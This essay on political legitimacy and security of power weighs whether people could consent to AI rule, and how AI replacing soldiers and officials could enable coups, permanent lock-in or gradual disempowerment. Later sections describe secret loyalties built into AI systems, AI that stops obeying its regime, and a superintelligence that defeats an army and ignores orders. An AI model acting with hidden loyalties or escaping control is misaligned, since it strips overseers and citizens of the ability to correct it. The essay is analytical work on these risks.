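A right to decide wrongly is easiest to defend when the people who decide are the ones who suffer. An adult Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion even if refusing is fatal. But if the patient is the Witness's small child, courts in many countries will order the transfusion even though the parent's belief is just as sincere, because the life at risk is the child's.

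A majority is usually more like the parent than the patient. If opinion in the whole population matches the 60 to 40 vote and the virus kills people at random, about 1.2 million of the three million dead will be people who opposed the release. Requiring everyone's consent would not solve this, because without the vaccine the disease kills 30,000 people a year, many of whom would have wanted the vaccine. Since no option lets everyone face only the risks they have chosen, people need some procedure for deciding together. The losing side can reasonably be expected to accept ordinary risks, but a 6 per cent chance of death is a hundred times the yearly risk from the disease.

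The majority has an even weaker claim to decide if its decision puts all the danger on a few people. Suppose the virus harms only people with a certain gene, who make up one in fifty of the population, and kills half of them. It would kill 500,000 people, and the vaccine would take almost seventeen years to save as many. For Christiano, the majority has a right to decide only because everyone has equal standing, so it has no right to make a decision that denies some people that standing. A court should therefore stop the release. If every court refused, it is hard to see why an AI that could stop it should not do so. But this would not give the AI a right to govern, just as someone who prevents a stranger from pushing a child under a train gets no right to run the stranger's life.

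Bentham's Bulldog observes that few people object to denying children the vote, and he doubts that badly informed adults have an inalienable right to decide matters that affect enormous numbers of others. Children need someone to decide for them under any system, but they get the vote when they grow up, and until then the adults who decide for them have to answer to other adults. People under a permanent AI ruler would never get to take over the decisions.

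Foreigners are harder to protect, since self-government gives a country the right to run its own affairs but does little to settle who else may object. Suppose the virus would turn dangerous only in a neighbouring country of thirty million people, all of whom oppose it. A joint ballot counting everyone in both countries would reject it by fifty million to thirty million, so widening the vote would protect the neighbours without any AI. Countries do not let their neighbours vote on health policy, but a treaty or an international court can sometimes provide some of the same protection.

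People who build dangerous AI also impose a risk on others, but unlike the majority in the vaccine example, they have not held a vote. As Teslo (2026) points out in *Building an unpopular world*, Anthropic's head of alignment has put the probability of human extinction above 10 per cent, so developers are asking everyone to accept that danger for a future that most people find unappealing. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that most of the 2,000 American adults surveyed between 29 September and 5 October 2025 did not support developing human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable.

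### Voting to give up the vote

A people might also freely choose an AI ruler. If 80 per cent of well-informed voters wanted to hand over power permanently, it would seem odd to stop them in the name of self-government. John Stuart Mill considered a similar puzzle about individuals in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought people should be free to do almost anything that harms only themselves, but not to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to abolish it.

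A permanent handover is worse in one respect, because it binds people who took no part in the choice. If adults live from 18 to about 80, then after thirty years roughly half of all adults will have been too young to vote on the handover, and after sixty years nearly all will. People born in a democracy also inherit a system they did not agree to, and may inherit debts and badly placed dams, but they can vote to change the constitution and can remove the dams.

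Bentham's Bulldog compares handing power to AI with electing representatives and with leaving the world to the next generation. The first comparison fails because representatives have to stand for election again. The second is better because older people do give up control for good, but they give it to people who will have to live with the results and will later hand over control themselves.

Past votes to hand over power are poor evidence of free consent. In December 1851 Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, the elected president of France, seized power, arrested thousands of opponents and then asked voters to approve. About 7.4 million voted yes and fewer than 700,000 voted no. A year later voters made him emperor by an even larger margin, and in May 1870 they endorsed his regime again by more than four to one. That September the Prussians captured him in battle, and two days later Parisians proclaimed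 a republic. The French regained their power because a foreign army had beaten his, and an AI that could prevent all wars would remove that possibility.

Granting power for a short time avoids much of the difficulty. In an emergency, the Roman republic could appoint a dictator for no more than six months. Rost gives the example of Cincinnatus, who took the post in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to step down and could have punished him for refusing.

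### What people want

Polls give little sign that people would vote to hand power to AI. Teslo reports a Blue Rose Research poll that asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. She stresses that respondents were rejecting AI "gone right". The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs online discussions with people around the world, came closest to asking whether better decisions confer a right to rule. It asked people in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues what AI should be allowed to decide even if it decided more accurately than humans.

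| Question or statement | Result | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Humans should make all major decisions | 68% want this | Blue Rose Research, from Teslo: just over 2,000 US adults, published 28 November 2026 |
| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it | The same poll |
| AI should be subservient to humans | 85% agree | Sentience Institute: 1,344 US adults, November 2026 |
| AI deciding the rules everyone lives under, if it is more accurate than humans | 65.8% say never | Collective Intelligence Project: 1,103 people in 69 countries |
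| AI setting a criminal sentence, on the same assumption | 70.6% say never | The same survey |
| AI could make better decisions on my behalf than elected representatives | 36.6% agree | The same survey |

Musk's prediction that people will live "like pet Labradors" raises the question of whether they would mind being dependent if their keeper were kind. The Blue Rose result on living in a world run by superintelligent AI suggests that most Americans would mind. YouGov's *How much responsibility do we have to treat human-like AI well?*, an older British poll, asked how a superintelligence would treat people, and 42 per cent expected it to treat them poorly, against 15 per cent who expected it to treat them well. People who expect poor treatment have a reason to refuse such dependence even if they wouldn't mind being well-kept pets, so this result is better evidence of fear than of how much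 they value independence.

In the Global Dialogues, over a third of people thought an AI could decide better than their representatives, but only 3.7 per cent wanted an AI to make community decisions for them. Many people seem to make Estlund's distinction between expertise and authority. However, only 8.4 per cent wanted another human to decide for them, while 49.7 per cent chose an AI that would help them understand the issues while they decided. Some apparent distrust of AI may therefore be a dislike of handing decisions to anyone.

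In three survey rounds between March and August 2025, each with about 1,000 people, the Collective Intelligence Project asked whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. A large minority, about 37 per cent, said yes, according to Agnew, the project's research director. From these answers, the project concludes in *A global snapshot of trust and AI* that people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. Headlines like that can give the impression that most people said yes.

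The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* states that 58 per cent of people trust chatbots more than their representatives. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) gives the same figure for a different claim, that 58 per cent trust their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28 per cent who trust elected officials to do so. If Project Liberty's version is right, between 30 and 58 per cent trust their chatbot but not elected officials, depending on how many trust both.

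Trusting a chatbot is also very different from wanting it to govern, because its users can ignore it or close the window. The project found that people trusted the chatbots but not the companies that make them, and those companies could retrain a chatbot that held power.

All these figures need some caution. The Global Dialogues recruit people online, and 67 per cent of participants in the ninth round were under 35, so the samples do not represent the world's population. Wording also affects the results. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55 to 77 per cent.

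### Popularity and consent

A poll is not consent, even if it is well worded. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, describe ordinary polls as collecting quick opinions on options someone else has chosen. Respondents do not have to hear the other side or defend their answers. In a deliberative poll, a representative group studies and discusses the question before answering. This better shows what people would think if they knew more, but it still records the views of a sample. Revel and Pénigaud doubt that a people has one settled will a good enough method could measure, and they warn against treating any such summary of opinion as a binding decision.

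Consent means agreeing to something in particular, with a real chance to refuse. A patient who tells a pollster that surgeons are trustworthy has not agreed to an operation. A 90 per cent majority also cannot consent for the other 10 per cent of a country, who in the vaccine example would number five million. A vote can still bind people who did not consent to its result, but their main reason for accepting it is that the procedure was fair and they may win next time. A permanent handover to AI would remove their chance of winning a later vote.

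Sixty-eight per cent of Americans want humans to make all major decisions, so Americans have not consented to a handover to AI. This does not prove that a handover would be bad for them, because people sometimes oppose reforms that they later value. Supporters might predict that people would be grateful afterwards, but gratitude would be weak evidence if the AI by then controlled what people read and what their children learned.

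## How safety from removal changes a ruler

Even people who accept a ruler need to know how it will behave once they can no longer remove it. Security of power is how safe a ruler is from losing office. It is conditional for a prime minister who will keep winning elections as long as she governs well, and unconditional for a dictator whose army will keep him in power even if his people starve.

A ruler's insecurity can also be unconditional. If rival officers overthrow the president every few years regardless of what the president does, presidents can't make themselves safer by governing well.

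Safety from removal gives a self-interested ruler a reason to care about the future, but it can also take away the fear of being punished for abuse.

### Longer horizons

Suppose a canal costs a ruler 10 now and pays the ruler 1 in each later year in office. If the ruler has an 80 per cent chance of surviving in office each year, the expected return is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on, or 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so the ruler would lose by building it. With a 95 per cent chance, the expected return is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, and the canal is well worth building. The ruler breaks even at a yearly chance of about 91 per cent. An impatient ruler needs more security than that. If the ruler could earn 5 per cent interest elsewhere, the return with a 95 per cent chance of survival would be worth only 9.5 today, just short of the cost.

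The American economist Mancur Olson built a theory of government on this effect. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) starts with a puzzle from China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory and also used his army to suppress bandits, including a large roving band led by a man called White Wolf. Most people there apparently much preferred Feng, even though he robbed them every year while the bandits soon moved on.

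Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything because the next bandit would take whatever he left. A stationary bandit, who controls all the theft in one place and collects it as taxes, does better by taking only part of what people produce. People who can keep some of their harvest will plant more, so there is more to tax next year. A stationary bandit also has reason to stop anyone else from robbing or killing his taxpayers, and to pay for things that make them richer.

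If a stationary bandit expects to lose power within a year, he will behave like a roving one. He gains by seizing any property worth more than a year's tax on it, refusing to repay his debts and printing money. Olson thinks subjects therefore had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king". Hereditary succession may also have helped them. A king's son is very unlikely to be the best person for the job, but a king who cares about his heir has a reason to care how the country does after he dies.

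Elected leaders often have even shorter careers than dictators, but Olson argues that in a secure democracy the courts and laws outlast them, so people sign very long contracts and set up trusts for their great-grandchildren. No court can hold an autocrat to his promises, and he may become desperate or die without an heir. Olson knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had all respected their subjects' property.

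Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of the theory assumes the stationary bandit maximises profit, and cites Stalin and Mao as rulers who did not. Mao stayed in power through a famine that killed tens of millions of the people he taxed. Olson himself wrote that autocrats did the most harm to their societies through their appetite for military power, prestige and territory. Expecting to rule for a long time makes a ruler work towards the future they want, which may be terrible for everyone else.

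### Weaker discipline

Even Olson's ideal autocrat, secure and far-sighted, raises taxes until a further rise would shrink the economy enough to reduce his revenue. If he takes a third of national income, he gets only a third of the benefit of any public works. A flood barrier that costs 10 million and adds 20 million to national income would bring him less than 7 million, so he would not build it. A ruling majority earns wages and profits as well as collecting taxes, so it has more to lose from a weak economy and will stop raising taxes sooner. But some groups in a democracy have much worse incentives than an autocrat. A lobby whose members earn one per cent of national income bears only one per cent of what a favour costs society, so it gains as long as that cost is less than a hundred times what it receives.

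The fear of removal can restrain a ruler where self-interest does not. A self-interested ruler abuses power when:

Gain from the abuse > value of keeping office × added risk of removal

Suppose holding office is worth 1 a year. For a ruler with a 95 per cent chance of keeping office each year, being in office next year is worth 20, made up of 1 for that year and 19 for the years after it. A ruler who commits an abuse that adds 20 percentage points to this year's risk of removal therefore expects to lose 4. For a ruler with an 80 per cent chance of keeping office, being in office next year is worth only 5, so the expected loss from the same added risk is 1. The table shows what four rulers would do if each could build the canal and could also commit an abuse worth 3.

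| Ruler | Chance of surviving a normal year | Chance of surviving the year of the abuse | Return on the canal, which costs 10 | Cost of the abuse, which gains 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe while governing well | 95% | 75% | 19 | 4 | Builds the canal, avoids the abuse |
| Safe whatever happens | 95% | 95% | 19 | 0 | Builds the canal, commits the abuse |
| In danger, and more so after an abuse | 80% | 60% | 4 | 1 | Builds nothing, commits the abuse |
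| In danger whatever happens | 80% | 80% | 4 | 0 | Builds nothing, commits the abuse |

In this analysis, rulers behave best under conditional security, because they can expect a long future in office but could lose it by abusing power. When abuse adds no risk of removal, any gain makes it worthwhile, and only the ruler's own values can prevent it. An AI that nobody could remove would be in this position, so its conduct would depend entirely on its alignment.

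Secure leaders also seem less willing to accept limits on their power. In *Resilient leaders and institutional reform*, Besley, Persson and Reynal-Querol (2016) studied leaders since 1875 and treated it as a sign that a leader was hard to replace if they died in office or if a natural disaster struck during their tenure. In both cases, the country was less likely to adopt strong constraints on the executive. Dying in office is a doubtful measure, since a leader may stay until death because there are no constraints. Natural disasters are better evidence because leaders can't cause events such as earthquakes, though an emergency might delay reform for reasons unrelated to the leader's security.

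### Rulers who fear removal

A frightened ruler can be more dangerous than a secure one. The more a ruler threatens people, the less they dare to tell him, and the less he knows about who wants him gone. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Communist ruler of Romania. In late 1989 he stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest, apparently expecting the crowd to cheer, but it jeered, and within four days he and his wife were dead.

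Suppose a ruler has a 40 per cent chance of being popular. A crowd always cheers a popular ruler, and sometimes cheers an unpopular one out of fear. If it cheers an unpopular ruler only 10 per cent of the time, a ruler who hears cheering has an 87 per cent chance of being popular. If it does so 90 per cent of the time, the chance is only 43 per cent, so he learns almost nothing from the cheering.

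Wintrobe concluded that a dictator has more reason to be afraid as his power grows. Gehlbach and colleagues show that this is not always so. A large secret police makes it easier to stop a revolt, and would-be rebels, like the ruler himself, cannot tell how unpopular he is. In their model, a very repressive ruler survives by sending out the security forces as a precaution, while a mild one can trust the support he sees. The ruler most at risk is moderately repressive and probably unpopular. He gambles that his apparent support is real, and his opponents take the opposite gamble. Partly free elections can help him, because a win may persuade his opponents that he has support even if he cheated.

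The dilemma can ruin a country even when the ruler survives, as when frightened Chinese officials reported harvests that did not exist. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* that the problem reinforces itself. Repression makes a dictator safer for now but makes losing power later more dangerous for him. He therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty rather than competence, and nobody who knows better can stop his next bad decision. Their examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. A dictator who expects to be shot when he leaves office badly wants to stay in power. That could deter him from abuses that might bring him down, but it also gives him a reason to commit any that make him safer.

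Many dictators try to coup-proof their rule by arranging the army and government so that nobody in them can seize power. One common method is to purge able officers and promote loyal ones. This can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In 1999 the Pakistani prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and lost power to him within hours.

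Because of this danger, Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, expected dictators to purge when a coup was unlikely to succeed, rather than when they were most at risk. She collected news reports on 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003 and found military purges in 320 of about 3,200 leader-years. Dictators who had taken power in a coup purged most in their first few years, when their risk of facing another coup was unusually low. Other dictators purged least at the start, when they faced more danger. Dictators seem to purge because they fear a future coup, and to do so while they are temporarily safe from one. News reports may have missed purges in the most secretive countries, and the study left out North Korea for lack of information.

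Fear of removal can also make rulers obstruct progress. In the nineteenth century the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted railways and factories, which might have made their countries much richer. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that these rulers feared the merchants and industrial workers that railways and factories would bring. On a scale where British industrial output per person in 1900 is 100, Germany's output rose from 8 in 1800 to 85 in 1913, while Russia's rose from 6 to 20.

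In the model, a new technology raises the ruler's income but unsettles the country, which can make the ruler easier to replace. Citizens are also more likely to replace a ruler who refuses a useful technology. The figures below are calculated from invented numbers, in which the technology raises the ruler's income from 100 to 110.

| Ruler's position | Chance of survival with the technology | Chance of survival without it | Expected income with it | Expected income without it | Decision |
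|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rivals | 50% | 40% | 55 | 40 | Adopts it |
| Partly secure | 75% | 90% | 82.5 | 90 | Blocks it |
| Completely secure | 100% | 100% | 110 | 100 | Adopts it |

Acemoglu and Robinson think the landed elites of Britain and Germany were secure enough to allow industry, and that politicians in the United States faced too much competition to prevent it. Russia's rulers were less secure than those elites but faced less competition than American politicians, and they blocked industry until they lost the Crimean War and saw that a backward country was easier to invade. A world government would have no foreign enemies, so it would lack this reason to modernize.

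The theory fits these countries well, but a ruling class is easy to label "partly secure" once we know that it resisted railways. Russian landowners also had a lot to lose from any change, since they lived off the labour of serfs until 1861. Still, the model gives good reason to doubt that a little more security always improves a ruler's conduct.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

Every human ruler has needed the support of others, such as soldiers, officials, party members or voters, to stay in power. Selectorate theory explains a ruler's policies by how many of these supporters the ruler needs. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and Siverson define the selectorate as everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in power.

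Suppose a ruler has a billion dollars to spend on staying in office. If the support of 1,000 generals and officials is enough, the ruler can give each of them a million. If the ruler needs ten million voters, the same money comes to 100 dollars each, and a clean water supply would probably win more of them over. A selfish ruler who needs many supporters therefore provides public goods, which benefit everyone, including opponents, because they are the cheapest way to buy support. The fewer supporters a ruler needs, the less the ruler provides to everyone else. A ruler who could replace soldiers and officials with machines might need hardly any supporters.

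The size of the selectorate also matters. A dictator who needs 1,000 supporters and can choose them from a million party members can easily replace any of them, so each will stay loyal for a smaller reward. A king who needs the support of 1,000 out of 1,500 nobles has to treat them better.

*Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) adds that leaders need to spend less to keep their supporters as time passes. New leaders accept help from anyone and later discard the people they distrust. Fidel Castro appointed 21 ministers in 1959, and six of them were gone by the end of 1960. Because supporters know this may happen, a new leader has to pay them well. Those who remain after the early years expect to stay, so they will defend the leader for less, and the leader can spend less on the public too.

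They tested this on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019, using a scale from 0 to 1 for the size of the coalition.

| Outcome | Coalition size rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | Leader goes from first to tenth year in office |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefits provided | Up by about 1 standard deviation | Down by about 0.13 |
| Public services open to all political groups | Up by about 0.4 | Down by about 0.1 |
| Freedom of assembly | Up by about 1.2 | Down by about 0.2 |

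On these figures, the number of people a leader has to please matters far more than how long the leader has been in office. The effect of time in office is also fragile. When Melnick and colleagues compared each leader only with the same leader in other years, of the policy results, only those for freedom of assembly and torture remained statistically significant. The average leader lasts only about four years, which leaves few years to compare. Time in office also had no significant effect on health, education or defence spending.

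The effect of coalition size is larger, but it may be overstated. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) built the scale from the ratings of V-Dem, a project that asks experts to score countries' political institutions. The outcomes in the table also come from V-Dem, and experts who think of a country as democratic may give it high marks on everything.

Political scientists have argued for years about whether coalition size explains anything that democracy in general does not. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone criticised early tests of the theory for a statistical step that credited coalition size with everything it shared with democracy. Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of the method but reported that new tests without that step still supported the theory. For air pollution, *Winning coalition size, state capacity, and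 time horizons* finds little support for the theory in its simple form. A large coalition leads to cleaner air only if the state can enforce rules and the regime expects to last. That fits the canal example, since cleaning the air can take longer than many governments last.

### Why losers accept defeat

Elections can remove a ruler only if the ruler agrees to go and the losing side agrees not to fight. The political scientist Adam Przeworski explains this agreement by self-interest. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), he imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. The hope of keeping office gives the government no reason to behave well, because nothing it does affects the coin. Even so, the losers may prefer to wait for the next toss rather than start a war.

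Suppose the winning party gets 70 per cent of the benefits of politics and the loser gets 30. A party that has just lost but will win half of all future elections can expect 30 now and an average of 50 afterwards. If it fights instead, it has a 40 per cent chance of winning all the benefits, but the war destroys three-tenths of them. Fighting is therefore worth only 28, so the party accepts defeat. If the winners then rig the system so that the losers get 10 for ever, fighting becomes the better choice.

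The losers must also expect to survive. A politician who can go home after losing, keep their property and stand again has much less reason to cling to office than Ceaușescu, who did not have that option. Protecting defeated leaders therefore also protects everyone else. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses?* quotes Przeworski's description of a consolidated democracy as one where all the losers want is "to try again within the same conditions under which they lost".

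Elected leaders can easily lose office, but their lives, parties and chances of returning are fairly safe whatever the result. They therefore have less to fear from losing power than a dictator does, though voters can still punish them.

The arrangement is stronger in richer countries. In *Democracy as an equilibrium*, Przeworski (2005) reports that a democracy had an expected life of about eight years if income per person was below 1,000 dollars, in 1985 prices, and eighteen years if it was between 1,000 and 2,000 dollars. When he wrote, no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina in 1976, where income per person was 6,055 dollars. He explains that people in rich countries have too much to lose from a struggle for dictatorship.

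According to LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014), each peaceful change of government makes another more likely, and a country becomes safe from constitutional breakdown after between five and nine such changes. This pattern may exist partly because countries that were stable for other reasons had time for more peaceful changes.

Przeworski also thinks voting prevents violence by showing how many people each side could bring to a fight. He concedes that this worked best when all men were about equally strong or equally armed. Once war depends on professionals and technology, a majority of votes no longer shows who would win.

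### Evidence on time in office and term limits

Dictators who stay in power for a long time seem to govern worse. *The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012) linked long years in office to slower growth, higher inflation and worse institutions in Africa and the Near East. Olson's theory would predict the opposite if rulers who had served longer also looked further ahead. But a dictator who has ruled for thirty years may be old and have few years left, so past tenure is a poor guide to how far ahead a ruler looks. Oil money or a weak opposition may also have let the ruler stay in power without governing well.

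Other evidence is less clear. In research summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, personalist dictatorships, where one person holds most of the power, appear to grow more slowly than other countries under some measures of personal power but not others.

Term limits prevent long tenures, but they also weaken the incentive to govern well, because voters cannot reward a leader in a final term with another one. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan measured this effect in Brazil, where mayors could serve two terms in a row and the federal government audited towns chosen by lottery. Mayors who could run again stole 27 per cent less than mayors who could not.

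By contrast, the *Political Life Cycles* results suggest that forcing leaders out would bring in new ones who provide more, though the study did not test term limits. Incumbents also have a large advantage. Przeworski reports that presidents who run for re-election win two times out of three, and that most presidents who leave office do so because of term limits.

These findings are easier to reconcile if the value of a term limit depends on how well elections work. Where voters can dismiss a thieving mayor, they lose some control under a limit in return for a modest gain from new leadership. A limit would be far more valuable in a country where voters cannot dismiss their rulers, because it might be the only thing that ends a bad ruler's term. But rulers in such countries can often abolish it. In 2018 China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to two.

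## Secure power when AI replaces soldiers and officials

A president who has abolished term limits still needs soldiers, police officers and tax collectors, and any of them can refuse an order. In August 1991, the plotters against Gorbachev had tanks in Moscow and planned to have a special KGB unit storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Romania's army shot at protesters for several days in December 1989 and then turned against Ceaușescu.

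Refusal does not always stop an order. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing, so the Chinese government jailed him and found commanders who would. But a ruler who may have to replace many generals must still consider which orders the army will accept.

AI could remove a ruler's need for human cooperation step by step. Machines that fight and police would let a ruler use force without asking anyone to shoot at their neighbours. AI administrators would let the ruler collect taxes and run the ministries even if every official walked out. If AI also did most of the country's work, a general strike would do the ruler very little harm, and the ruler's security would no longer depend on the cooperation of soldiers, officials or workers.

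Some of this is already happening, and not only in dictatorships. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems in use under different kinds of government and finds that the same features, such as heavy reliance on automation, centralised data and gaps in oversight, support authoritarian practices in all of them. The systems don't have to be advanced or even accurate, since a police force that often arrests the wrong people can still frighten everyone else.

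AI soldiers could also be better than human soldiers at refusing unlawful orders. If developers trained a model to reject such orders and the training worked, every copy would reject them, even where a frightened conscript would obey. The danger therefore depends on whom the AI soldiers obey and who can change that.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a few people might get AI systems to obey them. The head of a government or company could openly replace staff with AI that is loyal to the leader rather than the law. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a system. The army could then buy the system after it passed its tests, and it would later act for whoever it secretly served. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, break into military computers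 or design new weapons.

A plot is easier to hide when it needs fewer people. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, a plot with fifty members has an 8 per cent chance of staying secret, while a plot with three has an 86 per cent chance. An AI with a secret loyalty could also pass it on to successors it helps to build, so the loyalty could outlast the people who instilled it.

A successful coup may not last, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself disempower people permanently, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the means of correction would fail. It is fairly easy to explain why they would fail inside the country, because court rulings and election results have no effect if the machines that should enforce them obey someone else. It is harder to explain why foreign governments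 would fail to act, or why the AI would keep obeying.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Threats of prison and appeals to patriotism don't work on an AI agent, so a regime has no leverage over one that stops following instructions. If AI also takes people's jobs, the regime will have more idle and discontented citizens.

This may well be true of a regime that fails to align its AI. The dictator would have replaced human guards who might overthrow him with machines that might do the same, and the citizens would gain nothing if the machines won and treated them no better. But if the regime can make its AI obey, discontented citizens will face an army that never changes sides.

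### Whether rivals would prevent a monopoly

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* goes further, arguing that artificial superintelligence (ASI) is likely to produce a global dictatorship in all but name, even if the AI is perfectly aligned and a democracy built it. Its premise is that liberal democracy needs a balance of power in which no single bad actor can do too much damage. Suppose DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the project decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the superintelligence can defeat it, and if Congress orders DARPA to hand the system over, DARPA can ignore the order.

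A reply beneath the essay gives several reasons to expect something messier. Dozens of serious competitors in rival countries are building AI, so none may get far enough ahead. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not establish stable governments there. Nuclear weapons gave their owners an extreme advantage without leading to world dictatorship. People inside an organisation often leak, sabotage or defect when their leaders try to seize power illegitimately.

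The example of Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq is weaker than it looks. American power failed there largely because governing a country takes huge numbers of loyal soldiers, police officers and clerks. AI might do that work, which nuclear weapons cannot. Much the same weakness affects a comment in the LessWrong discussion of the essay that Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, did not take over. He had no army of his own, and the soldiers who guarded the bombs would not have followed him. The point about insiders holds as long as the project needs many of them.

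The argument about rivals is much better. A project leader who fears three equally advanced competitors cannot count on defeating them all. For some years AI would also depend on its host country for electricity, repairs and staff, as the reply points out, which would give democratic institutions time to act. But competition between countries prevents only a world dictatorship. Four great powers could keep one another in check while each had a ruler whom nobody at home could remove. Russia's defeat in the Crimean War pushed its rulers to allow industry, which needed educated workers, but a ruler with automated factories could prepare for war without educating anyone.

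The essay describes two solutions. One is for AI to progress slowly and be spread so widely that no new generation can overpower all the copies of the previous one, although this would also give terrorists access to it. The other is a superintelligence that itself protects democracy and refuses orders to violate people's liberties.

### Lock-in

Lock-in means that institutions or values can no longer be changed from within. Dictatorships have so far been bad at achieving it, because dictators die, their heirs want different things, and officials reinterpret the founder's instructions until little is left of them. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do, could solve all these problems for a ruler. Computers can store an AI's goals exactly and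 correct copying errors. If later AIs disagreed about what the founder wanted, they could start up a stored copy of an earlier AI and ask it. The paper concludes that a dominant institution run by such AIs could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Hypothetical numbers can illustrate how much each threat to a ruler matters. If a ruler's chance of losing power is the same every year, the average length of rule in years is one divided by that chance.

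| Remaining threats to the ruler, with yearly chances | Yearly chance of losing power | Average length of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt or coup 4%, death 3%, foreign defeat 2% | 8.7% | 11 years |
| Death 3%, foreign defeat 2% | 4.9% | 20 years |
| Foreign defeat 2% | 2% | 50 years |
| Foreign defeat 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

An AI army that ended all revolts would add only nine years, on average, to this ruler's time in power, while removing the last serious threat would add 950. Foreign rivals therefore matter even if they never try to liberate anyone, because their existence makes it unlikely that a regime will last forever.

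Nobody can test a forecast about the next million years. *Weak point in "most important century"*, an older essay on the blog Cold Takes, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the blog's argument that this century could shape the whole future, and calls the blog's earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". That treatment drew on informal notes by Riedel, and the 2022 paper makes the case much more carefully. The paper establishes at most that a ruler with loyal AI and no rivals could make the regime permanent if they wanted to. Such a ruler might still choose to leave some room for change. Whether the regime lasts a thousand years or a million also doesn't matter to the people living under it, since either would make the handover or coup an irreversible error.

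### Losing control without a coup

People could lose control of their governments even if nobody tries to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people. Governments depend on taxes from their citizens' work and on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. As AI replaces workers and officials, governments will need citizens less, and voting may lose its influence even if elections continue. The paper compares such governments to rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and have less reason to please the public.

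Suppose a government gets 70 of every 100 dollars of revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. A general strike would cost it most of its income, so it has good reason to negotiate. If AI companies later pay 95 of every 100 dollars, the same strike would cost it only 5, and it could wait until the strikers go hungry.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that this would disempower everyone. People would lose their wages, but some would still own land, shares and the AI companies, and states could tax AI earnings. If the AI was aligned, the presidents and chief executives in charge would have truthful AI advisers to warn them when they were losing control. They would also be few enough to make a deal with one another. The essay therefore considers it about ten times less likely that all humans lose power to aligned AI than that a few humans end up with nearly all the power,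 or that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. Because the process would be slow, people could also wait and respond to problems as they appeared.

Ownership may protect people less than this suggests. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out in an interview with Robert Wiblin that England's aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads, though many had advisers who told them what was happening. Those advisers were not superintelligent. In any case, it makes little difference to most citizens whether all of humanity loses power or a few dozen people keep it.

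*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) instead criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster with no serious opposition. Their account includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. But people act on what they expect, as when depositors empty a bank because they think it will fail. Jedlička thinks the mere prospect of very powerful AI could set off mass movements and major conflicts that change the technology's course.

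He is surely right that people will resist, and the polls on rule by AI suggest that many would. But timing is crucial, because a strike that seriously threatens a government when it gets 70 per cent of its revenue from working people is a minor nuisance once it gets 5 per cent. Waiting to see what happens is also risky, because each replacement may look harmless and save money, and the strongest reason to resist may become obvious only when resistance has lost most of its power.

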